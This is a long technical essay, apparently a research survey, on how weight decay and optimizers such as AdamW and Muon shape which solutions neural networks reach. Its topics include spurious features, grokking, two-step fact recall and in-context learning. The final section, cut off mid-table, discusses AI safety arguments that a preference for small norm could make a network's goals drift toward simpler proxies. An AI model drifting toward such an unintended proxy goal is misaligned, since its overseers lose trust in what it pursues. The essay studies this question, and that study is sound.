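Most pretraining runs lower the learning rate during training. If it falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, the exponent in the first column drops to about 8, which still leaves less than 0.1% of the weight.

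The fine-tuning run would need about 693,000 steps to halve an unopposed weight. If the three-weight model fits the single example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 with weights (3, −2, 2), the run's 1,000 steps of decay would move them to (2.998, −1.997, 1.999). Its prediction for the unseen input (1, 0, 0) would go from 3 to 2.998, while the minimum-norm solution predicts 1. Brief fine-tuning therefore leaves the weights almost unchanged from pretraining along any direction that is flat for the fine-tuning data, which matters for behaviors that those data never trigger. In a nonlinear network, fine-tuning can still change such behaviors by moving weights that several computations share, but decay contributes almost nothing to this.

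### Decoupled decay in AdamW

Most language-model training uses AdamW, whose decay has a different form from a penalty on the squared norm. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Leaving out a tiny constant, AdamW updates each weight by

w ← w − η m/√v − ηλw.

If a weight's gradient stays the same from step to step, m/√v is +1 or −1, however small the gradient is.

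The older method, an L2 penalty, adds λw to the gradient before Adam computes its averages, so Adam rescales the decay as well. A weight with no gradient from the data then moves toward zero by about the learning rate η per step, whatever the value of λ. *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay* (Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes, 2020) found that the penalty's gradient can outweigh the data's gradient in these averages. Decoupling, which applies the decay separately from the averages, prevents this and makes λ easier to tune. In the paper's language and reinforcement-learning experiments, though, it gave no better results than a well-tuned penalty.

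If Adam with the older method converges, it does so where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero. AdamW instead converges where the average of m/√v equals −λw. The earlier two-weight model has one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 1. Its gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), but Adam's rescaling turns it into a multiple of (1, 1). Decay removes any difference between the two weights, so for small λ AdamW ends near (0.33, 0.33). The minimum-norm solution is (0.2, 0.4). AdamW's solution has a slightly larger squared norm, 0.22 instead of 0.20, but its largest weight is smaller. For the unseen input (1, 0), AdamW's solution predicts 0.33 and the minimum-norm solution predicts 0.2.

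Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a general result about the largest weight. They assume that AdamW computes each gradient on the whole training set, that the learning rate never rises but its sum over all steps is infinite, and that the average m has no longer a memory than v. If the weights converge, they converge to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the training loss subject to

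max |wᵢ| ≤ 1/λ.

To see where the limit comes from, replace m/√v by the sign of the gradient. The update is then

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ(−sign(∇L)/λ).

Each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way toward a corner of the box in which every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ. Weights inside the box can't leave it, and weights outside move toward it exponentially fast.

This limit does little to select among perfect fits. With λ = 0.1, it allows weights as large as 10, while language models commonly start with weights of about 0.02. Every perfect fit inside the box also satisfies the theorem's conditions, because its gradient is zero. Both (0.33, 0.33) and (0.2, 0.4) qualify, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. AdamW may still lead to some perfect fits inside the box rather than others, as it did in the example and as the low-rank attention layers of Kobayashi and colleagues suggest.

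Gradient noise also limits what decay can erase. Suppose that different batches of data push a weight up and down at random, with no consistent direction. Each push in AdamW has a size of about η, even if the gradients are tiny. The pushes add about η² to the weight's variance at each step, while decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of it, so the weight's typical size settles at

√(η/(2λ)).

With the pretraining values above, that is about 0.04. An exponent of 15 is therefore enough to erase a weight's starting value, but noise replaces it with a new random value. Only a weight whose gradient is exactly zero, such as one attached to a feature that never occurs, shrinks all the way to zero.

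### Muon and the largest singular value

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit. It takes the running average of the matrix's gradient and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, much as the sign function sets nonzero entries to ±1. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that Muon with decoupled decay leads to first-order solutions of a problem in which no weight matrix may have a singular value above 1/λ. The constraint is therefore on each matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm, whereas for AdamW it is on the largest absolute weight. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes the same geometry, in which each step moves the matrix part of the way toward an extreme point of the allowed region.

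Preferring a small spectral norm can mean the opposite of preferring low rank. In the earlier example of a 2 × 2 matrix with three entries fixed at 1 and the fourth, t, left free, the choice of norm determines t:

| Norm to minimize | Best t | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared entries | 0 | 1.62 and 0.62 |
| Sum of singular values | 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Largest singular value | −1 | 1.41 and 1.41 |
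| Largest absolute entry | Anything from −1 to 1 | Depends on t |

Minimizing the largest singular value makes the two singular values equal, whereas low rank would require one to be zero. As with AdamW, however, the theorem only sets a limit, so it doesn't rule out any perfect fit within that limit.

Weight decay does visibly limit the size of matrices trained with Muon. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, report that without decoupled decay the spectral norm drifts upward during training, which they trace to growing row norms. Their modified optimizer controls the row norms directly and is less sensitive to the decay coefficient λ, which suggests that much of decay's benefit under Muon comes from limiting matrix growth.

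### Normalization layers

Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. If a normalization layer directly follows a weight matrix, multiplying the matrix by any positive number leaves the network's function unchanged. Such weights have no minimum-norm solution, because halving them always reduces their norm without changing the function. The function a network computes therefore doesn't depend on the norm of these weights.

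Decay still affects training because it changes how fast the weights turn. Doubling the weights halves their gradient, and the same step turns longer weights by a smaller angle. With plain gradient descent, the speed of turning is therefore proportional to the effective learning rate,

η/‖w‖².

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so every gradient step makes them slightly longer. Without decay, they keep growing and their direction changes more and more slowly. Weight decay shrinks them at each step, which eventually balances the growth, and the weights then turn by about √(2ηλ) radians per step. For a learning rate η = 0.1 and a decay coefficient λ = 0.0005, that is about 0.6 degrees.

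Weight decay does more than change the effective learning rate. After a matrix's total norm has settled, a weight with no gradient still shrinks as exp(−ηλT) while gradient updates restore the others, so its share of the norm falls. Decay can therefore still remove unused weights, but it can't favor one function over another on the basis of needing a smaller overall scale.

### Language models that see each text once

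In most transformers, normalization comes before a weight matrix, so rescaling the matrix can change the network's output. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, nevertheless found that decay acts mainly through the effective learning rate there too. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for 50,000 steps in a single pass over web text. Even without decay, the gap between training loss and loss on new text was close to zero, so there was no overfitting for decay to reduce. Decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss.

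To test the explanation, they trained a model without decay but adjusted its learning rate at every step so that η/‖w‖, the effective learning rate for an optimizer like AdamW, matched that of a run with decay. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two runs then had matching loss curves throughout training. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with less precision, decay also kept training stable at a learning rate of 0.001, where all three runs without decay diverged late in training.

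D'Angelo and colleagues concluded that decay has no regularizing effect in this kind of training. Their runs provide little evidence about the choice among perfect fits, because a model that sees each text once never comes close to fitting its data perfectly. The runs were also short as measured by ηλT. Allowing for the falling learning rate, the exponent was about 1.65 with λ = 0.1, so decay alone would have shrunk a weight to roughly a fifth of its starting value. The conclusion fit the practice of 2024, when developers of language models could usually assume they would have plenty of new text.

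### Repeated data

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers increasingly have reason to repeat data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation by limiting models to 200 million tokens of web text but allowing any number of passes over it. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, too many passes raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

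They then tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size. The best λ was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these settings, larger models always did better. At the tuned peak learning rates, decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of e in 200 to 420 steps, compared with about 33,000 in the illustrative pretraining run.

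This is clear evidence that decay can regularize a language model, but not that it selects the minimum-norm solution among perfect fits. Decay this strong probably helps by keeping the model from fitting its training text too closely, as ridge regression does with noisy labels. The best strength also depends on whether the model will be used alone. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of many separately trained models, the average was best when each model had less decay and more passes over the data than was best for a model used alone, even though this made the individual models overfit more.

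Several 2026 studies agree that repeating training data changes the best amount of weight decay. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the loss at every computing budget when models saw each text once, but with 250 million distinct tokens and enough repetition, λ = 1.0 gave a lower loss than 0.1. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best decay increases with repetition, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. The training recipe in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also applies decay to the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens.

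### Forgetting early data

Even when decay doesn't reduce overfitting, it affects how long a training example influences the weights. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, point out that AdamW's final weights are a weighted sum of the starting weights and all the updates. The coefficient on the update from step s is the product of the factors 1 − ηλ for all later steps. In the illustrative pretraining run, this product falls by a factor of e about every 33,000 steps, so most of the final weights would come from the last fifth of training.

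Bordt and colleagues calculated from published training settings that the direct contribution of the first 40% of training had vanished by the end for OLMo-7B, an open language model. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1, the same was true of the first 10%. Their 124-million-parameter model still retained some of its starting weights. This calculation alone can't show that a model has forgotten its early data, because an early update can also have lasting indirect effects by changing later training.

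They therefore tested forgetting directly. They inserted benchmark questions into the training data of the small model, some of them 144 times, and continued training on new text. At first the model did much better on these questions than on similar ones it hadn't seen. This advantage disappeared after the model had trained on about five times as much new text as a common rule recommends for a model of that size.

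When Bordt and colleagues varied only the decay, forgetting the questions took about 120 steps at the strongest setting and 62,500 steps at λ = 0.1. In every case, the model forgot faster than the product of decay factors alone would imply, so new gradients must also overwrite what the model has learned. The model forgot even without decay. When the continued training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, some of the advantage remained. The experiments cover benchmark questions, and Bordt and colleagues caution that random strings or other unique information may behave differently.

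In one-pass training, then, decay favors the parts of the weights that the data keep reinforcing. This resembles selection among perfect fits, since the parts that the data don't support shrink in both cases. But in one-pass training the data that matter are the recent ones, and there is no fixed set of perfect fits for the weights to move along.

### Effects that appear only after pretraining

Weight decay can also make differences that loss on new text doesn't reflect. Han and colleagues pretrained models on 20 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. Three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters had the lowest pretraining loss with a decay of 0.5 or 0.6, but the best average results after fine-tuning with a decay of 1.0. For a 4-billion-parameter model, 1.0 was best by both measures. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the best values were 0.1 for pretraining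 loss and 0.3 after fine-tuning.

Some models with a higher pretraining loss therefore did better on the final tasks. This result is compatible with the finding of D'Angelo and colleagues, who measured loss during pretraining. The result shows that weight decay in pretraining changes how a model responds to later training, whereas decay during a short fine-tuning run has little time to take effect.

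### When decay matters

Image classifiers usually make many passes over their data and reach nearly perfect training accuracy, so they offer a closer test of whether weight decay affects the choice among good fits. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched decay on or off at different points while training networks for 200 passes over CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Turning decay off after about 100 passes did not measurably reduce test accuracy. Starting decay only after 50 passes raised the test error of a ResNet-18 network from 5% to 7%, and starting it even later gave no benefit over training without decay.

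In a third experiment, they applied decay for just 50 passes. Decay during the first 50 improved test accuracy by 1.92 percentage points, compared with 0.24 points for the next 50, although the later window left the network with a smaller final norm. In all these experiments, changing the decay late in training did move the weights, so the networks were still able to change. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that decay matters because it steers early training toward good regions of weight space, and that the exact solution reached within such a region matters little.

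The falling learning rate weakens this comparison. It dropped by 3% after every pass, so ηλT was much smaller for late decay. With momentum of 0.9, ordinary decay acts about ten times as fast, as Kim showed for linear models. At that speed, decay would shrink a weight that the gradient didn't oppose to about 0.6% of its size in the first 50 passes, but only to about 24% over the remaining 150, and to about 74% over the last 100. Golatkar and colleagues found the same pattern when they cut the learning rate in three steps, but the rate still fell over time. A test with a constant learning rate was inconclusive because the networks didn't train well enough.

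Bjorck and colleagues traced the timing effect to the effective learning rate. They found that the norm grows mainly at the start of training, so early decay keeps it small throughout, and each later step changes the weights' direction more. To test this, they trained networks without decay but rescaled the weights after each pass to match the norm of a network that had used decay. Rescaling roughly reproduced the effects of early, late and constant decay on accuracy. Since rescaling hardly changes the function of a network with normalization layers, the benefit must come from how it affects later training.

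The same study found that the norm grew much less when the images had randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. So a smaller norm doesn't show that one of these networks has learned a general rule. Golatkar and colleagues had already considered the effective learning rate, and their results suggest that a high rate helps mostly in the early passes. They also saw the timing effect in networks without normalization layers, so normalization can't be its only cause.

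D'Angelo and colleagues found further evidence that the final norm is a poor guide to test error. They trained ResNet-18 networks with the same decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered all the rates to the same small value. The networks ended with the same training loss and the same norm, but those that started with a large learning rate had lower test error. The researchers conjecture that decay keeps the loss from vanishing, so gradient noise persists and moves the network toward solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. Networks with the same product ηλ of learning rate and decay coefficient had similar test errors, which is consistent with this conjecture.

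These results conflict with the idea that decay improves ordinary image classifiers by finding a perfect fit with a smaller norm late in training. They don't conflict with the theorem of Boursier and colleagues, which concerns training that continues for a time of order 1/λ after the fit, without gradient noise or a falling learning rate. The grokking experiments come closer to those conditions. In the modular-addition runs of Nanda and colleagues, the exponent ηλT reached about 10 by the time the network generalized, and two very different rules fit the training data. Even in grokking experiments, Lin and Wang found that late changes in decay mostly affected the timing.

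Golatkar and colleagues measured accuracy only on test images from the same collection as the training images. Late decay moved the weights without changing that accuracy, but it could still have changed the networks' predictions on other kinds of images.

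## What low-norm networks do on inputs unlike the training data

Suppose two features always agree in sign in the training data. In one class, the first feature is 1, the second is 3 and the target is 1. In the other class, all three numbers have the opposite sign. A linear model fits this data perfectly whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, and the minimum-norm solution is (0.1, 0.3). The first feature supplies 0.1 of the output and the second supplies 0.9. For the new input (1, −3), on which the features disagree, the model predicts 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the sign of the larger feature. If the label depends on the first feature, the model gets every such input wrong, although it made no errors in training.

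Each feature's share of the output is proportional to its squared size, so the outcome depends on how the features enter the model:

| Version of the example | Share of first feature | Share of second feature | Prediction when only the second is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Absolute-value penalty | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| First feature has size 6 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
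| Both features have size 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ten copies of the first feature | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

When two features both predict the training labels, a squared penalty on the coefficients favors a feature that is copied across several inputs, because spreading weight over many inputs reduces the penalty. An image's background may have a similar advantage over a small object in front of it because the background covers many pixels. When each coefficient is a product of two weights, weight decay instead imposes an absolute-value penalty, which makes the output depend only on the larger feature.

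One training example on which the features disagree would be enough to determine the weights in this model. If the input (1, −3) has target 1, the only weights that fit the data perfectly are (1, 0), and the squared norm rises from 0.1 to 1. A model with more weights could instead keep relying on the second feature and memorize the exception.

### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied when large models rely on spurious features, which match the label in most training examples but not reliably elsewhere. In their Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the background is a spurious feature. The bird itself provides the core features. In a second dataset, CelebA,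 the task is to recognize blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender.

The researchers divided each dataset into four groups by label and spurious feature, and recorded the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate in any group. They weighted the training loss so that all four groups counted equally. They varied model size, using a ResNet for CelebA and a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random features for Waterbirds.

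| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model, worst-group training error | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Best small model, worst-group test error | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Large models, worst-group training error | 0% | 0% |
| Large models, worst-group test error | Over 60% | 42.4% or more |

Larger models had a lower average test error, but they did much worse on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land. They fitted every training example in these groups without learning a rule that worked for new ones. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, the harm from model size disappeared when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise or made the four groups equally large.

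Their explanation is that relying on the spurious feature can cost less norm. They analyzed a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number of noise features. The noise in each example is nearly perpendicular to the noise in every other, so the classifier can memorize an example by adding weight along its noise, with almost no effect on other predictions. Let n be the number of training examples, m the number of exceptions to the spurious feature, and σ² the squared length of each example's noise. For a margin of at least 1 everywhere, there is a classifier that ignores the core feature and has a squared norm of at most

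C₁ + C₂m/σ²,

while every classifier that ignores the spurious feature has a squared norm of at least

C₃n/σ²,

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. The second figure grows with the whole training set because the core feature is itself noisy, and the classifier has to memorize the examples on which it is misleading or too weak.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 50 of them exceptions, and σ² = 1. The spurious feature is exactly 1 or −1, and the core feature is the label plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. With a weight of 1 on the spurious feature, the 950 ordinary examples have a margin of 1 and the exceptions have a margin of −1. Raising an exception's margin to 1 by memorization adds 2² = 4 to the squared norm, so the total is 1 + 50 × 4 = 201. A classifier that uses the core feature needs a squared norm of about 460. With 200 exceptions, using the core feature would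 give the smaller norm.

Sagawa and colleagues' theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two features. The largest-margin classifier almost certainly has a worst-group error of at least two thirds if exceptions make up at most one in 2,001 examples, the spurious feature is precise enough, and there are enough noise features. Without noise features, a classifier trained on the weighted loss has no way to memorize, and its worst-group error can be below one quarter. The theorem assumes an extreme imbalance, but the simulation showed the same harm when one example in ten was an exception.

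Giving the exceptions more weight in the loss doesn't help a model that can fit every training example, because the largest-margin classifier depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each is weighted. Discarding ordinary examples does help. If only 50 of the 950 remain in the calculation above, the penalty for using the core feature falls to about 47. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the training data, with groups of equal size, and a large model's worst-group error fell to 15.1%.

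Stronger weight decay also lowered the worst-group error of large models, but raised their average error somewhat. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the limit of vanishing decay, where the classifier has to fit every exception. Strong decay probably penalizes memorization so much that a model can reduce its loss on the heavily weighted exceptions only by using the core features. Weak and strong decay can therefore have opposite effects on how much a model relies on a spurious feature.

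### When the core feature is reliable

This argument requires a noisy core feature. But classifiers also rely on backgrounds when an object's shape completely determines the label, and Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why. In their simplest model, the core feature equals the label and the spurious feature usually matches it. If the training data contain some exceptions, the largest-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, as happened above when the example (1, −3) was added.

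With real images, unlike in this model, a classifier needs a larger norm to fit more examples. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this for linear classifiers on random features of handwritten digits, and suspect that the norm grows because larger training sets include more hard examples. Fitting only the few exceptions, where the spurious feature does not match the label, therefore takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole training set. The classifier can use the spurious feature to help with the many ordinary examples and put only enough weight on the core features to fit the exceptions.

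Let r be the norm needed to fit the exceptions using core features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit all the examples that way. If the spurious feature is 1 or −1, its weight u in the largest-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ u ≤ 1/r − 1.

Reversing the spurious feature reduces an ordinary example's margin by 2u, so an example with a margin of 1 is then misclassified if u is above 0.5. The lower bound guarantees that u is above 0.5 when r is below 1/16. When r is close to 1, the upper bound keeps u close to zero. In the digit experiment, accuracy after this reversal fell steadily as the spurious feature matched the label more often in training.

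The theorem covers linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues found similar failures in ResNets. They added a colored line to CIFAR-10 images. The line's color correlated with the class only in training, and accuracy fell by about 10% or more when the correlation changed. In another experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, and the tint did not correlate with the label. Accuracy on all-green test images still fell by about 20% or more. The researchers traced this drop to a correlation between the label and a subtle difference between color channels.

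They also identified a failure unrelated to the minimum norm. Early in training, all examples have a similar loss, so the more common ones, in which the spurious feature matches the label, dominate the gradient and give that feature some weight. Without weight decay, the ratio of this weight to the core feature's weight shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is training time. Suppose both features have size 1 and the spurious one matches the label in 90% of examples. With exponential loss and weights that start at zero, the spurious weight is 17% of the core weight at t = 1,000 and 8% at t = 1,000,000. At t = 1,000, a spurious feature six times as large as in training would outweigh the core feature.

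Weight decay removes this effect only when the decay is extremely weak. In the same example, the penalized loss is lowest at a ratio of 19% for λ = 0.001 and 9% for λ = 0.000001. The spurious feature gets no weight only in the limit λ → 0.

Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a spurious feature that didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the largest-margin solution unchanged, yet the neural networks relied more on the spurious feature. A network's reliance on a spurious feature therefore doesn't prove that a preference for small norm caused it.

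*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) relates worst-group error to the direction of the final classifier's weights. For data that form Gaussian clusters, its formula splits the error into two parts: alignment with spurious directions, which raises it, and alignment with core directions, which lowers it. In this analysis, a small norm therefore affects the error only through the directions it favors.

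### Facts that training used in only one way

A network can also learn a general rule that fails on some of the facts it knows. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on two-step questions such as "When was Barack's wife born?" The network must combine two facts, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, without writing down the intermediate step.

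The facts came from a random graph of 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to others, which gives 40,000 single facts. The training data included all of these, plus about 274,000 two-step questions that used only 95% of the facts. The researchers then tested the neural network on two kinds of new two-step question. Some combined facts that had appeared in other two-step questions. The rest combined facts from the remaining 5%, called unfamiliar facts below, which the network had seen only on their own.

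An eight-layer transformer trained with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1 fit its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, its accuracy on the first kind of new question was at most 9.2%, but it was nearly perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on questions about unfamiliar facts stayed at zero through 2 million steps.

In a second task, the network had to compare two entities, for instance by age. Accuracy on new questions again rose long after the network had fit its training data, but this time it also rose on questions about unfamiliar facts.

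To find the circuits behind this difference, Wang and colleagues translated intermediate activations into the tokens they most resembled, and replaced activations with those from other inputs to see which replacements changed the answer. In the two-step task, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the intermediate entity, Michelle, and the upper layers then look up the second fact. Because the two groups of layers have separate weights, the network needs a second copy, in the upper layers, of each fact that serves as a second step. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both ages at the same time and the upper layers only compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough.

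The unfamiliar facts never served as a second step in training, so the network had no copy of them in its upper layers. Adding those copies would have increased the norm without reducing the training loss. A rough count of stored facts, which Wang and colleagues use as a stand-in for circuit efficiency, makes the comparison concrete:

| Solution | Facts stored | New questions, familiar facts | New questions, unfamiliar facts |
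|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize every answer | About 314,000 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Two-step rule, copying only what training needs | At most 78,000 | Right | Wrong |
| Two-step rule, copying everything | 80,000 | Right | Right |

Weight decay favors efficient circuits, so it strongly favors learning the rule over memorizing the training data, but it also slightly favors the incomplete version of the rule over the complete one. Similarly, a linear model trained with weight decay learns to give zero response to input directions that are absent from the training data.

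The count also explains why the speed of generalization depended on the ratio of two-step questions to single facts, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. At a fixed ratio, adding entities increases what memorization and the rule each require by the same factor. Wang and colleagues regard this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. They also found that stronger weight decay sped up generalization on familiar facts. That supports the first part of the account, but it doesn't test whether decay also keeps unfamiliar facts out of the upper layers. Even without decay, a network would have little gradient to put them there.

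### Sharing layers

If the missing copies cause the failure, a network that uses the same weights for both steps should avoid it. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share weights with the first four. Accuracy on unfamiliar facts then rose, although much later than on familiar ones.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, examined this more closely on a dataset of the same size. They trained a block of four layers and applied it one, two, four or eight times. When the block was applied once, accuracy on unfamiliar facts never rose. Learning to combine those facts took about 7,000 epochs (passes through the data) when it was applied twice, and about 2,000 when it was applied four times. These networks first memorized, then generalized to new questions about familiar facts, and generalized to unfamiliar facts only after mastering the familiar ones.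 An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as applying the block twice, never generalized to unfamiliar facts. All the experiments used a weight decay of 0.01, so the differences came from the architecture.

The two studies disagree slightly about where ordinary transformers fail. Wang and colleagues found the correct intermediate entity halfway through the network even for unfamiliar facts, and concluded that only the second step was missing. Kohli and colleagues found that the entity appeared only around the seventh of eight layers, too late for another lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the importance of the second step, since its transformers succeeded whenever the second fact was familiar and failed otherwise.

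Sharing weights between passes is not always enough for a network to generalize beyond its training distribution. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped transformer fit its training data perfectly and combined facts in its second pass, but its accuracy outside the training distribution was far from perfect. The second pass can reuse a stored fact about Michelle only if the intermediate result resembles the form in which Michelle appears as an input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* likewise improved generalization by aligning intermediate results with the inputs of the lower layers.

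A network can also appear to succeed on unfamiliar inputs by using a shortcut. In an early version of their experiments, Kohli and colleagues trained networks on chains of up to 40 steps, and the networks did well on chains of 80. Tests on 60-step chains showed that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations, because in that dataset a short ending nearly determined it. They then rebuilt the data so that each relation matched every entity with a different one, which removed the shortcut. With the new data, a network trained on chains of up to 16 steps could still handle 24 if it made more passes.

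A late rise in test accuracy (grokking) doesn't by itself show which circuit a network uses. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that some networks that had grokked did not use the general circuit, and that some networks had this circuit without having grokked.

### Answering from context or from memory

In the two-step task, weight decay affected how soon a network generalized. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found a case in which regularization changed which of two solutions lasted. They showed transformers eight labeled images of handwritten characters, then a ninth to label. Three of the eight always belonged to the same class as the ninth, so a network could copy their label, a form of in-context learning. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could instead store the labels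 in its weights.

Copying a label from the context and recalling a stored label both give the right answer in training, but they differ on other inputs. The researchers tested for copying by relabeling the classes at random as 0 or 1, which made stored labels useless. They tested for stored labels by removing the matching examples from the context.

Without regularization, the networks first learned to copy, then lost this ability as they slowly came to rely on stored labels. The training loss kept falling during this change. With an L2 penalty, copying lasted until training ended, and the use of stored labels faded instead. When the penalty was too strong, copying faded again, but stored labels didn't replace it.

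Singh and colleagues concluded that copying needs a smaller norm than storing labels. This is plausible because one matching rule works for all classes, while the norm needed to store labels grows with the number of classes. However, they inferred this from which strategy lasted and did not measure the two circuits separately. Copying faded without a penalty, which also shows that ordinary training can favor the higher-norm solution. The researchers suspect the reason is that matching by attention is never perfectly sharp, so stored labels can reach a slightly lower cross-entropy loss.

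Weight decay preserved copying when applied to the feedforward layers or to the layers that process the images, but not when applied to the attention layers alone. Earlier work suggests that feedforward layers hold much of what a transformer memorizes, so decay there would mainly penalize stored labels.

The opposite result is also possible. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyzes a minimal model in which in-context learning fades only with regularization. Once the model has memorized its training data well enough, the loss barely pushes the attention weight upward. A penalty on that weight can then shrink it until in-context learning disappears. The penalty removes whichever circuit the training loss no longer supports, if the penalty applies to that circuit's weights.

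The two strategies also partly overlap. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading of copying in a two-layer transformer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, and found that a hybrid replaced it. The network chose among the labels present in the context, but used stored knowledge to decide which one matched the image. When the two labels in the context were swapped, the network followed the context early in training but later followed what it had learned in training.

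Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, and the switch between them took place in the first. On data that only copying could solve, a new network had difficulty learning, but one given the second layer of a network using the hybrid learned quickly. When strategies share weights, their norms don't simply add up, which makes their efficiency harder to compare. The training data can also determine whether copying lasts. It did when one of the images in the context was identical to the image to be labeled. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a theoretical model to derive the rise and fall of in-context learning from properties of the data distribution.

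For unfamiliar inputs, the right strategy depends on the prompt. The network should follow the context when the prompt introduces new labels, but rely on stored knowledge when the prompt contains a mistake.

### The cheapest computation that fits

In all these cases, more than one computation fits the training data, and a preference for small norm favors the one that needs the least weight. The network carries out the same computation on new inputs, whether or not it is appropriate there. The preference favors copying rather than storing thousands of labels, but it also favors a spurious feature if memorizing the exceptions to that feature takes less weight than correcting a noisy core feature.

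The architecture influences which computation has the smallest norm because it determines how many weights each computation needs and which weights it can share. In the earlier example with two features of size 1 and 3, if each feature connects to the output through a single weight, the larger one supplies 90% of the output. If the network can instead reach the larger feature only through three layers with one weight in each, using that feature alone takes three weights of about 0.69, with a squared norm of 1.44. Using the smaller feature alone takes a single weight of 1, with a squared norm of 1, and any mixture of the two features has a larger norm than that. The minimum-norm solution therefore doesn't use the larger feature, and for the input (1, −3) it predicts 1 instead of −0.8.

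## Whether a small norm favors particular goals

Weight decay can favor a goal only if networks that pursue it need smaller weights than networks that pursue its rivals. A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese lies in the corner could learn to seek the cheese or the corner. Which goal needs the smaller norm depends on the features and layers each requires. AI safety researchers have nevertheless made several general arguments about how weight decay, or a preference for simplicity, would affect goals. Their conclusions differ, partly because they measure simplicity in different ways.

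### Drift toward simpler goals

One argument generalizes from the cleanup stage of grokking, in which a network loses its memorizing weights once it has learned a general circuit. If weight decay simplifies whatever it can without raising the training loss, it should simplify goals too. A network with the intended goal would drift toward a simpler proxy that fits the training data equally well, and a network with an unintended goal would drift toward an even simpler one. Goals would keep changing after performance had stopped improving.

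This assumes that a simpler goal needs a smaller norm, that both goals fit the training data equally well, and that the weights can move from one goal to the other. A small model shows how much depends on these conditions. Let the network's score for the right move be

m₁ + ρm₂,

where m₁ is the strength of the intended goal, m₂ is the strength of the proxy, and the training target is a score of 1. If ρ is above 1, the proxy needs less strength than the intended goal to produce the same score. Each strength is the product of two equal weights.

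Suppose the intended goal supplies almost the whole score. Decay keeps the score below 1 by a small amount, λ. This shortfall raises the intended goal's weights exactly as fast as decay shrinks them, but it raises the proxy's weights ρ times as fast. The proxy's strength therefore grows as exp(2λ(ρ − 1)t) until it begins to replace the intended goal as the main source of the score.

If each strength is a product of three equal weights, the push on each weight depends on the product of the other two. A weak proxy then shrinks, and a proxy takes over only if it starts with more than 1/(1 + ρ²) of the score. The middle column below is for a proxy that starts with 0.1% of the score.

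| ρ | Two weights per goal: λt until the proxy supplies half the score | Three weights per goal: share the proxy needs at the start |
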